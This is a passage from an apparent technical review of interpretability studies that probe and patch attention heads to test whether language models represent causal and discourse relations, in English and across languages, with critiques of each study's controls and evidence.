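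| **Probe on BLOOM-560M** | 38.1% |

The best probe beats the jointly trained DisCoDisCo by about 10 points, but that version of DisCoDisCo uses XLM-RoBERTa-base, a far smaller model than Aya-23-35B, which makes the lead less impressive. When trained separately on each dataset, with a choice of underlying models, DisCoDisCo does better than the Aya probe on 25 of the 26 datasets.

Fine-tuned systems have improved since then. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.2% for the winning system, which uses a single Qwen3 model with about 4 billion parameters for all languages. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the 2025 competition had more datasets and a slightly different set of 17 labels.

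A simpler baseline is a classifier that always answers ELABORATION, the most common class, which covers spans that add detail. It would correctly label 27% of the test pairs in the Aya probe's table of errors. The probe correctly labels 62% of the same pairs, so the attention weights clearly contain information that helps to identify relations.

### Results for causal relations

Several of the 17 classes involve causes or conditions, and the Aya probe's accuracy varies widely between them:

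| Class | What it covers | Test pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CONTINGENCY** | Conditions, such as "if" and "unless" | 749 | 64% |
| **CAUSAL** | One event leads to another | 2,070 | 47% |
| **EXPLANATION** | One span gives a reason or justification for the other | 761 | 24% |
| **TEMPORAL** | Order in time | 1,483 | 55% |
| **STRUCTURING** | Lists, alternatives and parallels | 3,165 | 59% |
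| **TOPIC-CHANGE** | A shift to another topic | 2,461 | 69% |

Eichin and colleagues put the first three classes in a larger causal and argumentative group. Probes on single layers do worse on this group than on structuring relations. The weakness is in CAUSAL and EXPLANATION, since the probe does better on conditions than on structuring relations.

Confusion between CAUSAL and EXPLANATION accounts for little of the probe's error on these two classes. Even if we count them as the same answer, the probe gets only 46% of their pairs right. It most often mislabels both as ELABORATION. It gives that label to 239 of the 761 EXPLANATION pairs and labels only 180 correctly. It labels only 92 of the 2,070 CAUSAL pairs as TEMPORAL, so it seldom mistakes a cause for a mere sequence of events.

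A more serious limitation for causal chains is that the labels don't record which span states the cause. "The toaster heats, so the bread toasts" and "The bread toasts because the toaster heats" could both count as CAUSAL. A probe could label both correctly without information about which event caused the other, so even perfect accuracy on this class wouldn't show that attention encodes the direction of causation.

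### Transfer between languages

If the same heads respond to the same relation in two languages, a probe trained on one language should work on the other. These are some of the accuracies for Aya-23-35B, in per cent:

| Trained on | English | Chinese | Portuguese | Thai | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 58.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 | 22.4 | 37.3 |
| **Chinese** | 23.5 | 60.6 | 26.0 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
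| **Portuguese** | 40.8 | 31.9 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 |
| **Thai** | 26.3 | 20.4 | 40.5 | 86.6 | 35.9 |
| **Turkish** | 20.7 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| **All 13 languages** | 60.2 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 53.8 |

Eichin and colleagues conclude that the models' representations generalise across languages, partly because a probe trained on all the languages usually matches or beats one trained on a single language. Spanish gains the most, at 7.6 points, followed by Turkish at 6.9. Chinese gains only 2.0 points from the 12 other languages, so Chinese examples alone can give the probe nearly all of its accuracy on Chinese.

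Transfer between English and Chinese is weak. A probe trained on English loses about 19 points when tested on Chinese instead of English, and one trained on Chinese loses 37 points when tested on English instead of Chinese. The amount of data probably contributes, since there are nearly eight times as many English examples as Chinese ones. We also don't know what a probe would score on each language by always giving that language's most common label, so it is hard to say how much relation-specific information transfers.

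The annotation framework seems to matter at least as much as the language. A probe trained on Portuguese gets 51.0% on Thai but only 41.0% on Spanish, which is closely related to Portuguese. Most of the Portuguese data and all of the Thai data follow the Penn Discourse Treebank framework, while the Spanish data follow a different one. Braud and colleagues show that label frequencies in the 2025 data depend on the framework, so a probe can benefit from a matching framework even if the languages have little in common.

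Chinese is another example. The probe trained on Chinese transfers best to Spanish, at 42.0%, and one of the two Spanish datasets comes from a Spanish-Chinese treebank that also supplies some of the Chinese data.

### Layer by layer

Eichin and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each layer of Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rises quickly in the early layers and levels off around layers 10–15. No single-layer probe reaches 50%, while a probe on all layers together reaches 58.2%, so the layers must contain partly different information. Accuracy on structuring relations peaks around layers 5–15, and explanations remain difficult to classify at every layer.

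In later layers, the curves for Turkish and Thai drop by "almost 50%", which must mean almost half their value, since no curve is high enough to lose 50 percentage points. The Chinese curve drops less, and all three rise again in the final layer. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent relations most similarly across languages. Studies of hidden states test this more directly.

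The paper doesn't make clear what the curves measure, so it is uncertain how far the drop supports this. The values make more sense if each curve shows a probe trained on one language and tested on all 13. With all layers available, the Thai-trained probe scores 27.5% on this test and the Turkish-trained one 23.9%. If the Thai curve instead showed accuracy on Thai text, it would be odd for every layer to stay below 50% when the combined probe gets 83%.

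On this reading, patterns a probe learns in the later layers from Thai or Turkish work less well for other languages. That would fit the suggestion about the middle layers, but it wouldn't mean the later layers lose information about causal relations in Thai or Turkish.

### An early search for shared heads

Eichin and colleagues don't report which heads their probes rely on, but an earlier study, *It's All in the Heads* (Tikhonov and Ryabinin, 2021), did report this for a different task. It used Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, in six languages. In "The town councilors refused to give the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the classifier predicts whether "they" means the councilors or the demonstrators.

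Their main model was XLM-R-Large, a multilingual model with no causal mask. It has 384 heads, as many as Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. For each head, they measured the average attention between the pronoun and each of the two candidates, and took the difference. They then trained a linear classifier, which gives each head's difference a fixed weight and adds up the results. Trained on English, it averaged 66.7% accuracy on the other five languages, where guessing would give 50%.

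To find shared heads, Tikhonov and Ryabinin trained a classifier on each language and picked the five heads that ranked highest on average. They tested these heads in new classifiers and in an older method that needs no training, which scores each candidate by how many heads give it the most attention:

| Heads available | Classifier trained on English, tested on five languages | Untrained method, six languages |
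|---|---|---|
| **All 384** | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| **Five shared heads** | 66.3% | 65.6% |
| **Five random heads** | 63.9% | 56.6% |

The trained classifier works almost as well with five random heads as with the shared ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that a few heads specialise in the task. The untrained method gives better evidence, because it gains about 9 points when it uses the shared heads. But the labelled examples used to choose those heads came from all six languages, so the test of transfer is less independent than it looks.

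The study provides almost no evidence about Chinese because it included only 16 Chinese sentences. Working out who feared violence also draws on knowledge about causes, but an attention head that helps link a pronoun to a noun doesn't necessarily respond to causal relations in general.

### Connectives, genre and English data

The Aya probe does best on Thai, which Aya's developers don't list as a supported language. A likely reason is that the Thai dataset contains only explicit relations, which are marked by a connective such as "because". A probe could do well on such data by detecting a small set of words. Connectives may also explain why conditions, usually marked by a word like "if", are much easier to classify than explanations, which writers often leave unmarked.

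Eichin and colleagues tested how much the probe depends on attention between the two spans. The Aya probe's accuracy was 53.7% with only the between-span numbers ($C$), 45.5% with only the within-span numbers ($D_1$ and $D_2$), and 58.2% with all three. Attention between spans therefore adds information, and it was more useful than attention within spans in all 23 models. But the probe can reach much of its accuracy without it. For example, a connective at the start of the later span could change the attention within that span.

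The probe can also use genre as a shortcut. Question-and-answer relations are common in dialogue, and some annotation frameworks don't use certain labels at all. If attention patterns show whether a text is a conversation or a news article, the probe can rule out some labels without identifying the relation. Testing on a genre that was absent from training, in a language that was present, would help separate these explanations.

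English makes up 53.5% of the examples, but that can't explain all of the results. A probe trained only on English averages 43.7% across the datasets, compared with 58.2% for one trained on every language. The English scores may be too high, because two of the largest English datasets annotate some of the same *Wall Street Journal* articles. Braud and colleagues found that articles in one dataset's test set appeared in the other's training set, and changed the split for 2025. They also removed part of the Russian data because of faulty annotations.

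Eichin and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, compared training languages, and tried average weights in place of maximum ones, which lowered the Aya probe's accuracy to 54.2%. They don't report several other controls that would help with interpretation:

- **Random labels:** Giving each type of example an arbitrary label would show how much a probe of this size can learn by memorising.
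- **An untrained model:** Attention in a model with random parameters still depends on the words, so a probe might detect "because" even there. Only accuracy above that level would reflect what the language model learned in training.
- **Connectives alone:** A classifier that sees only the connective would show how much the attention weights add.
- **Explicit and implicit relations:** Separate scores would show whether the probe still works when no connective marks the relation. Some of the datasets already record this distinction.

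None of these controls would show whether attention distinguishes causes from effects. That would require a probe that predicts which of two clauses states the cause. Researchers could train it on English sentences with "so" and "because", then test it on Chinese sentences in both clause orders. Leaving some connectives out of training would make it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising individual words.

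### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the attention weights, but not that the language model uses it. The probe learns from labelled examples how to combine the weights, and later layers may not combine them the same way. For example, a head might attend strongly to "because" wherever it appears. This would help a probe recognise causal relations, even if the head copied so little from the word that removing the head left the model's answers unchanged.

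A classifier can score poorly even if the model represents the information. The model may represent explanations, which scored 24%, in its hidden states or in attention patterns that are lost when only the maximum is kept. Inconsistent labels across datasets could also have lowered the score.

Eichin and colleagues don't examine the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether models whose attention is easier to probe also answer causal questions better. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the models use this attention to answer, since larger models tend to do better at both. Testing whether a model uses a head's attention requires intervening on that head.

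## Interventions on attention heads in English causal sentences

When researchers change the output of attention heads while a model completes English sentences with "because" or "so", a few heads in late layers and a small fraction of the model's internal connections affect the result. These experiments come closer to showing what a model uses than attention weights or probes do. But most of them would give similar results if the model only tracked which words go together, or whether a sentence contains a contrast, so they are weak evidence that the model represents causes.

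### Patching a "because" sentence

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model to another. It works best when the two prompts differ by one word and have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The pairs in *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (Lee, Lum et al., 2024) come from templates like "John had to [action] because he is going to the [location]". For example, "John had to pack because he is going to the airport" makes sense, but replacing "pack" with "pray" makes the sentence odd.

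The model has to predict the last word, so both prompts stop just before it. The outcome is the difference between two logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before the softmax. With invented numbers, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "John had to pack because he is going to the" and store the output of every head. The logit for "airport" is 3 higher than the logit for "church".
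2. Run the model on the same prompt with "pray". Now "airport" scores 2 lower than "church", a difference of −2.
3. Run the "pray" prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its stored output from step 1. The later layers compute as usual, and the difference rises to −1.
4. Calculate how much of the gap this head has closed:

$$\frac{-1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.2$$

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every head gives each one a score. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

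In this example the patched model still prefers "church", so a test that only counted right answers would miss the head's effect. Huang (2026) illustrates the problem in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* with GPT-2 small, which got 99.5% of the prompts right in a copying task and none in an arithmetic task. An intervention can't lower a score of zero, and when accuracy is near 100% it can make a model less confident without changing its answer.

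The direction of the patch also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that copying the original value into the changed run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the changed value into the original run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads both carry "pack" to the end of the prompt, either may restore the answer, but the model can do without one if it has the other. Lee and colleagues don't make clear which direction they used.

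### Early attention, late effects

Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They first measured the share of each head's attention that runs between the cause clause and the effect clause. The heads with the highest shares were concentrated in the first 2–3 layers. Heads that attend to "because" or "so" were spread more widely, though somewhat concentrated in the earlier layers.

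Lee and colleagues then applied activation patching to about 31,000 sentences from five templates. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle to last layers. Three stood out in most templates: layer 11 head 2, layer 10 head 0 and layer 8 head 8. They conclude that the early layers pick up the syntax of a causal sentence and certain late heads process its meaning.

The late heads show much less attention between cause and effect, yet they affect the answer more. One reason is that the attention measure adds up the weights from every word in the later clause, while the answer depends on the last position. Suppose that in a late head, the weight from the final "the" to "pack" is 0.9, and all other weights between the clauses are zero. The prompt has 11 tokens, including a start token, so the weights in the attention matrix add up to 11, and the head's share is 0.9 divided by 11, or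 8%. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of 21%, even though it wouldn't single out the word that the answer depends on.

An attention sink could widen the gap between early and late layers. Once the start token receives most of the attention weight, little remains for attention between clauses. If GPT-2's sink forms after the first few layers, attention between cause and effect would drop in the later layers whatever the sentence was about.

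A head's attention to the cause may have no effect on the model's answer. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this general limit of attention weights.

Patching misses some heads too. Both prompts contain "because", so a head that responds only to that word has the same output in both runs. Swapping the outputs would change nothing, and the head would score 0 even if the model couldn't complete the sentence without it. Removing the head can reveal its contribution. When Huang set the heads of GPT-2 small to zero one at a time, four of the five with the largest effects on the copying task were in the first two layers. The low patching scores of early heads therefore don't rule out that GPT-2 uses them in causal sentences.

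### The missing non-causal comparison

To show that the early attention is related to causality, Lee and colleagues would need to find less of it in sentences without a causal link. Their templates include such sentences, for example "Alice went to [location] and she [verb] [object]", but they report no comparison with them, so the early heads may simply link any two neighbouring clauses.

The patching experiment also lacks a control without "because". The prompt "John had to pack and he is going to the" would probably also make "airport" more likely than "church". A head that associates packing with airports could produce the whole effect, whether or not the sentence contains "because".

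*Locating Causal Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a course project that repeats the study on four sizes of GPT-2, provides some evidence on this. In all four models, attention between cause and effect was again concentrated in the early layers. The project also patched sums in words, such as "John had 6 apples but now has 10 because Mary gave him 4". These are the main heads it lists for GPT-2 small, next to the original ones:

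| Study | Sentences | Main heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Lee and colleagues** | Actions, places and objects | Layer 8 head 8, layer 10 head 0, layer 11 head 2 |
| **Course project** | Actions, places and objects | Layer 8 head 8, layer 10 head 0, layer 10 head 10 |
| **Course project** | Sums | Layer 9 head 8, layer 10 head 2, layer 10 head 6 |

Two of the three original heads appear again with the same kind of sentence, but none appears with sums, even though the sums also use "because" and "so". If these heads processed causal connectives in general, we would expect them in both lists. They seem more closely tied to what people do in particular places and with particular objects.

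In an earlier study with better controls, *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used Winograd sentences. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but replacing "successful" with "available" makes it refer to George. They swapped internal vectors between the two versions in ALBERT, a model without a causal mask. ALBERT uses the same 64 heads in every layer, and 23 of them had a significant effect in at least one layer and position.

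Swapping hidden states between versions that differed in wording but not meaning ("available" and "accessible") had no significant effect. Yamakoshi and colleagues also made versions in which only grammar ("wasn't" or "weren't") identifies the person. In these versions, the information took a more direct route from the verb to the pronoun. This suggests that some of the heads are specific to working out the situation, though the main analyses cover only the 58 of 200 sentence pairs that the model got right in both conditions.

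### Swapping "so" for "but"

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, changed the connective and kept the first clause the same. Their prompt offers two continuations, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The first is correct after "Bob is hungry, so", and the second is correct after "Bob is hungry, but". A head that only associates hunger with canteens can't distinguish these prompts, so this is a better test of whether the model uses the connective.

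They worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and patched single connections. A connection carries the output of one component, such as a head, into the input of a later one. The effect of connection $e$ is

$$g(e) = L(x_{\text{but}} \mid do(E = e_{\text{so}})) - L(x_{\text{but}}),$$

where $L$ is the logit difference between the two continuations and $x_{\text{but}}$ is the prompt with "but". The term $do(E = e_{\text{so}})$ means that the connection carries its value from the "so" run while the rest of the model processes the "but" prompt.

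Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}})^\top \, \nabla_v L(x_{\text{but}}).$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of the earlier component $u$ in each run. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the input to the later component $v$. If the output has two entries that differ by 0.5 and −0.2 between the runs, and the gradients are 2 and 1, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which made it about a thousand times faster for Miao and Kan. It assumes the effect grows in proportion to the change, so it can be wrong when the two runs differ a lot.

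Miao and Kan ranked the connections by estimated effect and patched the top ones together. They report faithfulness, the patched logit difference as a percentage of the full model's difference on the original prompt. These are the averages over 13 relations between clauses:

| Connections patched | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| **Circuit for the specific relation** | About 90% with about 200 connections |
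| **Indirect-object circuit** | Levels off at about 50% |
| **Random connections** | Almost no recovery below 200 connections, and improvement only after 1,000 |

The indirect-object circuit comes from a different task, completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". It is a more demanding baseline than random connections because it contains parts that carry information to the end of a prompt.

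The baseline is also closer to the main result than the percentages suggest, because faithfulness starts well below zero. Before any patching, the model prefers the continuation for "but", and the average logit differences that Miao and Kan report put faithfulness at about −93%. On the 0-to-1 scale of the airport example, the specific circuits would score about 0.95 and the indirect-object circuit about 0.74. Connections from a task with no causal content therefore close roughly three quarters of the gap.

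### Results for causes and effects

Two of the 13 relations are causal. The second clause states the effect in Result, where the connective is "so", and the cause in Reason, where it is "because". Miao and Kan found lower faithfulness for these two relations, so the 90% average overstates faithfulness for causal sentences. A broader circuit that merges the connections for both relations did at least as well as the separate circuits. Miao and Kan suggest that the separate circuits overfit their examples.

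The indirect-object circuit also fell further behind on the causal relations than on easy ones such as "and", so causal completions seem to need something it lacks. But the circuits for any two relations share about 80–120 of their top 200 connections. Much of the circuit for "so" may therefore handle general parts of the task, such as reading the two options and choosing one.

Both sentences about Bob rely on the expectation that a hungry person goes to eat. "So" and "but" also differ in that "so" confirms this expectation and "but" denies it, which has little to do with causes. A model needs the same causal knowledge for both prompts, so patching between them mainly finds the parts that distinguish confirmation from contrast.

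A better test would replace "so" with "because", which turns Bob's hunger from a cause into an effect without moving the clause. Miao and Kan's dataset already contains such replacements, as one of five alternatives for each causal relation, but they average over all five. Anyone with the data could run the analysis on these pairs alone.

Even after GPT-2 medium was trained to pick the right next sentence from two options, its accuracy was close to chance, at 46% on the original prompts and 58% on the changed ones. Miao and Kan then fine-tuned it on separate examples of the task itself, which raised both figures to 80%. This fine-tuning may have partly produced the circuit, so we can't assume that ordinary training on text would. Miao and Kan found similar results in GPT-2 large after the same training. All their data are in English, so we don't know whether the same connections matter in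 other languages.

### Larger models

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, without fine-tuning them. The models completed sentences like "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" changes the answer from "able" to "unable". To keep the models from just pairing "so" with "able", they added sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team". Llama scored 0.96 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and Mistral scored 0.80.

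The researchers patched the attention output of whole layers rather than single heads. At the word "so" or "yet", patches in the early to middle layers changed Llama's answer. At the last token, only patches in somewhat later layers changed it, and replacing the whole hidden state there flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32. The model seems to combine the connective with the first clause in its early layers and to carry the result to the end of the prompt by about halfway through its layers. Replacing the feed-forward output had little effect.

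Bhattacharyya and Wein also trained probes on every head. At the connective, probes on two heads in layer 3 predicted "able" or "unable" almost perfectly, and probes on heads in layers 8–16 did well too. Patching at the same position changes the answer. Together, these results are better evidence than the probes alone that the model uses this information, but they don't show that it relies on those particular heads.

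The pair "so" and "yet", like "so" and "but", distinguishes a confirmed expectation from a denied one. Several attention layers in Llama pushed towards "unable" whatever the right answer was, and others towards "able", so part of their contribution is a preference for one of the two words. The hand-checked test set has only 30 samples, so the exact layers are uncertain.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied everyday causal reasoning without focusing on connectives. They gave 46 models and 142 people short scenarios. In one, soup is on a table and someone turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. Irrelevant details also affected the accuracy of people and models in similar ways.

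Studdiford and Lupyan then found neurons (single units in the model) that respond to a scenario's specific content and others that respond to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced the similarity between the model's answers and people's more than disturbing the abstract ones did. This fits the suspicion that heads in GPT-2 respond to particular actions and places. The abstract neurons may still be useful, because the researchers measured similarity to human answers, including wrong ones.

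### How stable and specific the circuits are

A head that affects causal sentences may also affect unrelated tasks. In Huang's experiment, zeroing one of the five most important heads for copying lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. The effect also appeared on new examples. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Lee and colleagues don't report the effect of their three heads on any unrelated task.

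Details of the code can also determine which heads look important. Huang found an existing program that zeroed part of a layer's output after the layer had combined its heads' outputs. None of the program's top five heads were among the top five from the correct version.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity for six tasks in five models, including small Llama and Qwen models. For each task, they used attribution patching to find a circuit for every example and kept the parts that appeared in at least half of them. They then measured how much more damage a task suffered from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's:

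| Parts in the circuit | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra loss of accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads and feed-forward parts** | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| **Single neurons** | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and feed-forward parts were therefore stable across examples but hardly specific to a task. None of the six tasks involved causal sentences, and Miao and Kan's circuits consist of connections, which are more fine-grained than whole heads. Still, Miao and Kan's circuits overlap enough that the same test is worth running on them. If the circuit for "so" is specific to that word, removing its connections should harm completions after "so" more than completions after "for example".

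The circuit found also depends on the method used to estimate effects. Li and Subramani compared two methods and found that their circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the parts that appeared in either one, while circuits for different tasks found with the same method shared 56%.

Even one method can find several circuits that work equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each alone got every example right. A circuit for "because" or "so" may also be one of many, in which case connections outside it could be just as important.

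Different circuits do not necessarily perform different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked about as well on the other's words. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency found different connections.

Bhattacharyya and Wein found that 51% of the 1,000 most important connections in their experiment were the same whether or not the prompt included worked examples. For sentences with negative verbs like "breaks rules", the figure fell to 33.9%. They suggest the model may process these verbs along different pathways, but the search could also have picked different connections for the same computation.

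Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend finding the stable part of a circuit by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most of the results. Miao and Kan ran each experiment five times on different samples, but they averaged the scores and don't report how many connections the five circuits for "because" or "so" shared.

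## Interventions on attention heads across languages

Researchers have tested which heads matter for "because" and "so" in English only. Learning whether Chinese causal sentences depend on the same heads would require patching heads on causal sentences in both languages, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Bhattacharyya and Wein say it is unknown whether their results for "so" and "yet" hold in other languages.

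The studies that do compare languages cover chains of facts, such as the capital of a person's country, and grammar, such as verb endings. In these studies, languages share many important heads, so they may well share some for causal chains too. But a shared head can attend to different things in different languages.

### A chain of facts in English and Italian

To name the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship, a model has to identify the country as the United States and then recall that its capital is Washington. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly in English but answers "Toronto" in Italian. Sun, Huang and colleagues asked in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026) whether the model lacks the fact in Italian or fails to retrieve it.

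They translated 82,020 two-step questions into seven languages. Using attribution patching, the fast estimate of patching effects, they ranked the model's heads on 100 questions per language. Seven of the top ten heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Removing the top 40 heads cut accuracy from 87% to almost zero, while removing random heads had little effect. (The 87% must come from selected questions, since the model gets only 23% of the English test questions right.)

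Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons in the feed-forward layers the heads draw on, and grouped the neurons by topic. One of the shared heads draws on a group for "America" in English and a group for "Canada" in Italian. They conclude that the model stores facts in neurons that all languages share, and that errors arise when heads route the wrong information.

As a check, they amplified the "America" neurons tenfold during the Italian question and suppressed the "Canada" ones. The answer changed to "Washington", so the later layers can turn a strong "America" signal into the right city, even in Italian. But this doesn't show that the head caused the error, because they changed only the neurons. The same fix would probably work even if the model had never linked Anna Faris to the United States in Italian. Copying the head's output from the English run into the Italian one would test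 the head more directly.

The wrong answer, "Toronto", is also odd because a head that picked Canada by mistake should have led to the capital, "Ottawa". Either the second step failed too, or the model associated the name with a city without following the chain.

### What retraining the heads shows

If misdirected heads cause the errors, retraining those heads should help, and retraining unimportant heads should help much less. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned selected heads on 2,000 Japanese examples and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then tested it on 1,000 questions in each of eight languages. These are the percentages of correct answers:

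| Heads tuned | Average of eight languages | English | Japanese | Chinese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15.34 | 23.02 | 9.99 | 19.36 | 19.96 |
| **20 most critical** | 18.16 | 27.28 | 19.61 | 20.95 | 20.04 |
| **40 most critical** | 18.64 | 27.41 | 20.28 | 21.19 | 22.05 |
| **160 most critical** | 18.01 | 27.28 | 19.61 | 21.19 | 20.95 |
| **100 least critical** | 17.58 | 26.67 | 17.05 | 20.29 | 21.53 |

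Tuning the 40 most critical heads adds 3.30 points on average. Tuning the 100 least critical heads, as a control, adds 2.24, about two thirds as much. The difference of 1.06 points is about 85 extra correct answers out of 8,000. It may well be real, but the table gives only one result per method, so we can't tell how much it would vary between training runs. The control also tunes more heads, but that probably isn't why it does so well, since tuning 160 critical heads worked slightly less well than tuning 40.

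Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on retraining the heads that supposedly misroute information. Perhaps the model learned something more general from the Japanese examples, such as the form of the expected answer, and could learn it through almost any heads. The English results also suggest this. Accuracy in English rose by 4.39 points, more than in any other language except Japanese, even though the heads supposedly already work properly in English.

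The control doesn't rule out misdirected heads as a cause of some errors. Training one part of a model can compensate for a fault in another, so tuning the least critical heads may have compensated for the faulty ones. For the same reason, the success of tuning the critical heads isn't good evidence that the fault was in them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes another way an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. In multilingual reasoning tasks, accuracy can rise simply because the model switches to answering in English or Chinese. Researchers therefore need to check what else the intervention changed.

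### Amplifying heads without retraining

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) changed attention heads directly in *Bridge Routing Heads*, so their results aren't affected by what a model learns from extra training. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on two-step questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately in the same language, so missing facts can't explain wrong answers. Llama answered only 30% of these questions correctly in Chinese.

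Kim and colleagues looked for heads that matter when the model has to work out the intermediate fact itself, but matter less when the question supplies it. In the Anna Faris example, that fact is the country. Their score for a head is

$$\mathrm{BRS} = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{both}}) - z(I_{\text{second}}),$$

where $I$ is the head's estimated importance for questions about the first step, both steps or the second step, and $z$ puts the three on a common scale. Heads that ranked highly in all five languages formed a shared pool. From the remaining heads, they formed separate pools for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

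They then replaced the output of each pool with its average output, which removes the information about the particular question. For Chinese questions, the probability of the right answer fell by these factors (converted from the published log-probabilities):

| Heads removed | Number | Fall in probability | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, shared pool** | 70 | 7.2 times | 1.05 times |
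| **Llama, Chinese pool** | 11 | 1.08 times | 1.01 times |
| **Qwen, shared pool** | 42 | 2.8 times | 1.02 times |
| **Qwen, Chinese pool** | 38 | 2.5 times | 1.01 times |

In Llama, nearly all of the effect comes from the shared heads. In Qwen, the heads selected for Chinese matter almost as much.

Kim and colleagues also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that the model got right in English but wrong in another language. In Chinese, this corrected 51.5% of the errors in Llama and 31.7% in Qwen, though the Qwen figure comes from only 79 questions. Averaged over the four languages, it corrected 45.3% of errors in Llama and 25.3% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected 10.2% and 5.4%. This control had about a fifth of the effect, compared with two thirds in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore much better evidence that the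 particular heads matter.

The cause of the original failures is less clear. The shared heads' outputs were almost exactly as strong on failed questions as on successful ones. Kim and colleagues leave open the possibility that the heads sometimes send the wrong information, as Sun and colleagues propose. But doubling the output of a head that carries "Canada" should make a Canadian answer more likely, so where amplification worked, at least some of the heads were probably already carrying the right country, and something else was outweighing them.

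### Heads that are specific to a language

Kim and colleagues describe the separate language pools as nearly disjoint. Their selection method partly guarantees this, because they remove the heads that all five languages share before forming the pools. The remaining overlap is small, but larger than chance would produce. The Chinese and Japanese pools in Llama contain 11 and 31 heads and share two of them. Pools of these sizes drawn at random from the model's 5,120 heads would share 0.07 heads on average. In Qwen, the Korean and Chinese pools share about 11 heads, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Some of this excess arises because the important heads are concentrated in a narrow range of layers.

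Other heads seem important for a language whatever the task. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, estimated how much each head contributes to predicting Wikipedia text in a given language. They then switched off the top 2% for that language, excluding heads that were important in every language. In Aya-23-8B, this raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 8.66 to 14.1 on Chinese text, while switching off random heads raised it only to 8.94. For almost every language, switching off its own heads did more damage than switching off another language's.

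These heads also affect which text a model relies on. In one prompt, a Chinese sentence describes Alice as a scientist and a Hindi sentence describes her as a teacher. Asked in English about her job, the model answers "teacher". When Liu and colleagues strengthened the Chinese heads or weakened the Hindi ones, the answer became "scientist". Over many such prompts, these interventions made models about 10 percentage points more likely to use the sentence in the target language.

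Heads like these could contribute to the differences Wang and colleagues found between Chinese and English. RCAR adds up all the heads in a layer, including any that respond to Chinese text regardless of its topic. If such heads attend more to subjects or to 一旦 ("once"), the Chinese scores would rise even in stories that involve no causes.

Important heads may also serve several purposes. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the heads most important for translation also harmed performance on multiple-choice questions in a single language, more than removing random heads did. If performance on causal stories in two languages depends on the same head, performance on almost every other task may depend on it too.

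### English and Chinese grammar

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by comparing tasks as well as languages. They began with the indirect-object task, in which the model has to choose between two names, such as "Susan" and "Mary", and the correct answer is the name mentioned only once. They ran it in English and Chinese on BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, and counted how often each head made a substantial contribution.

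Across heads, the English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English naming task and an unrelated English task. Much of the overlap between languages therefore seems to come from heads that are active in many tasks, but the same task in another language produces more overlap than a different task in the same language. Sun and colleagues reported seven shared heads without this kind of comparison.

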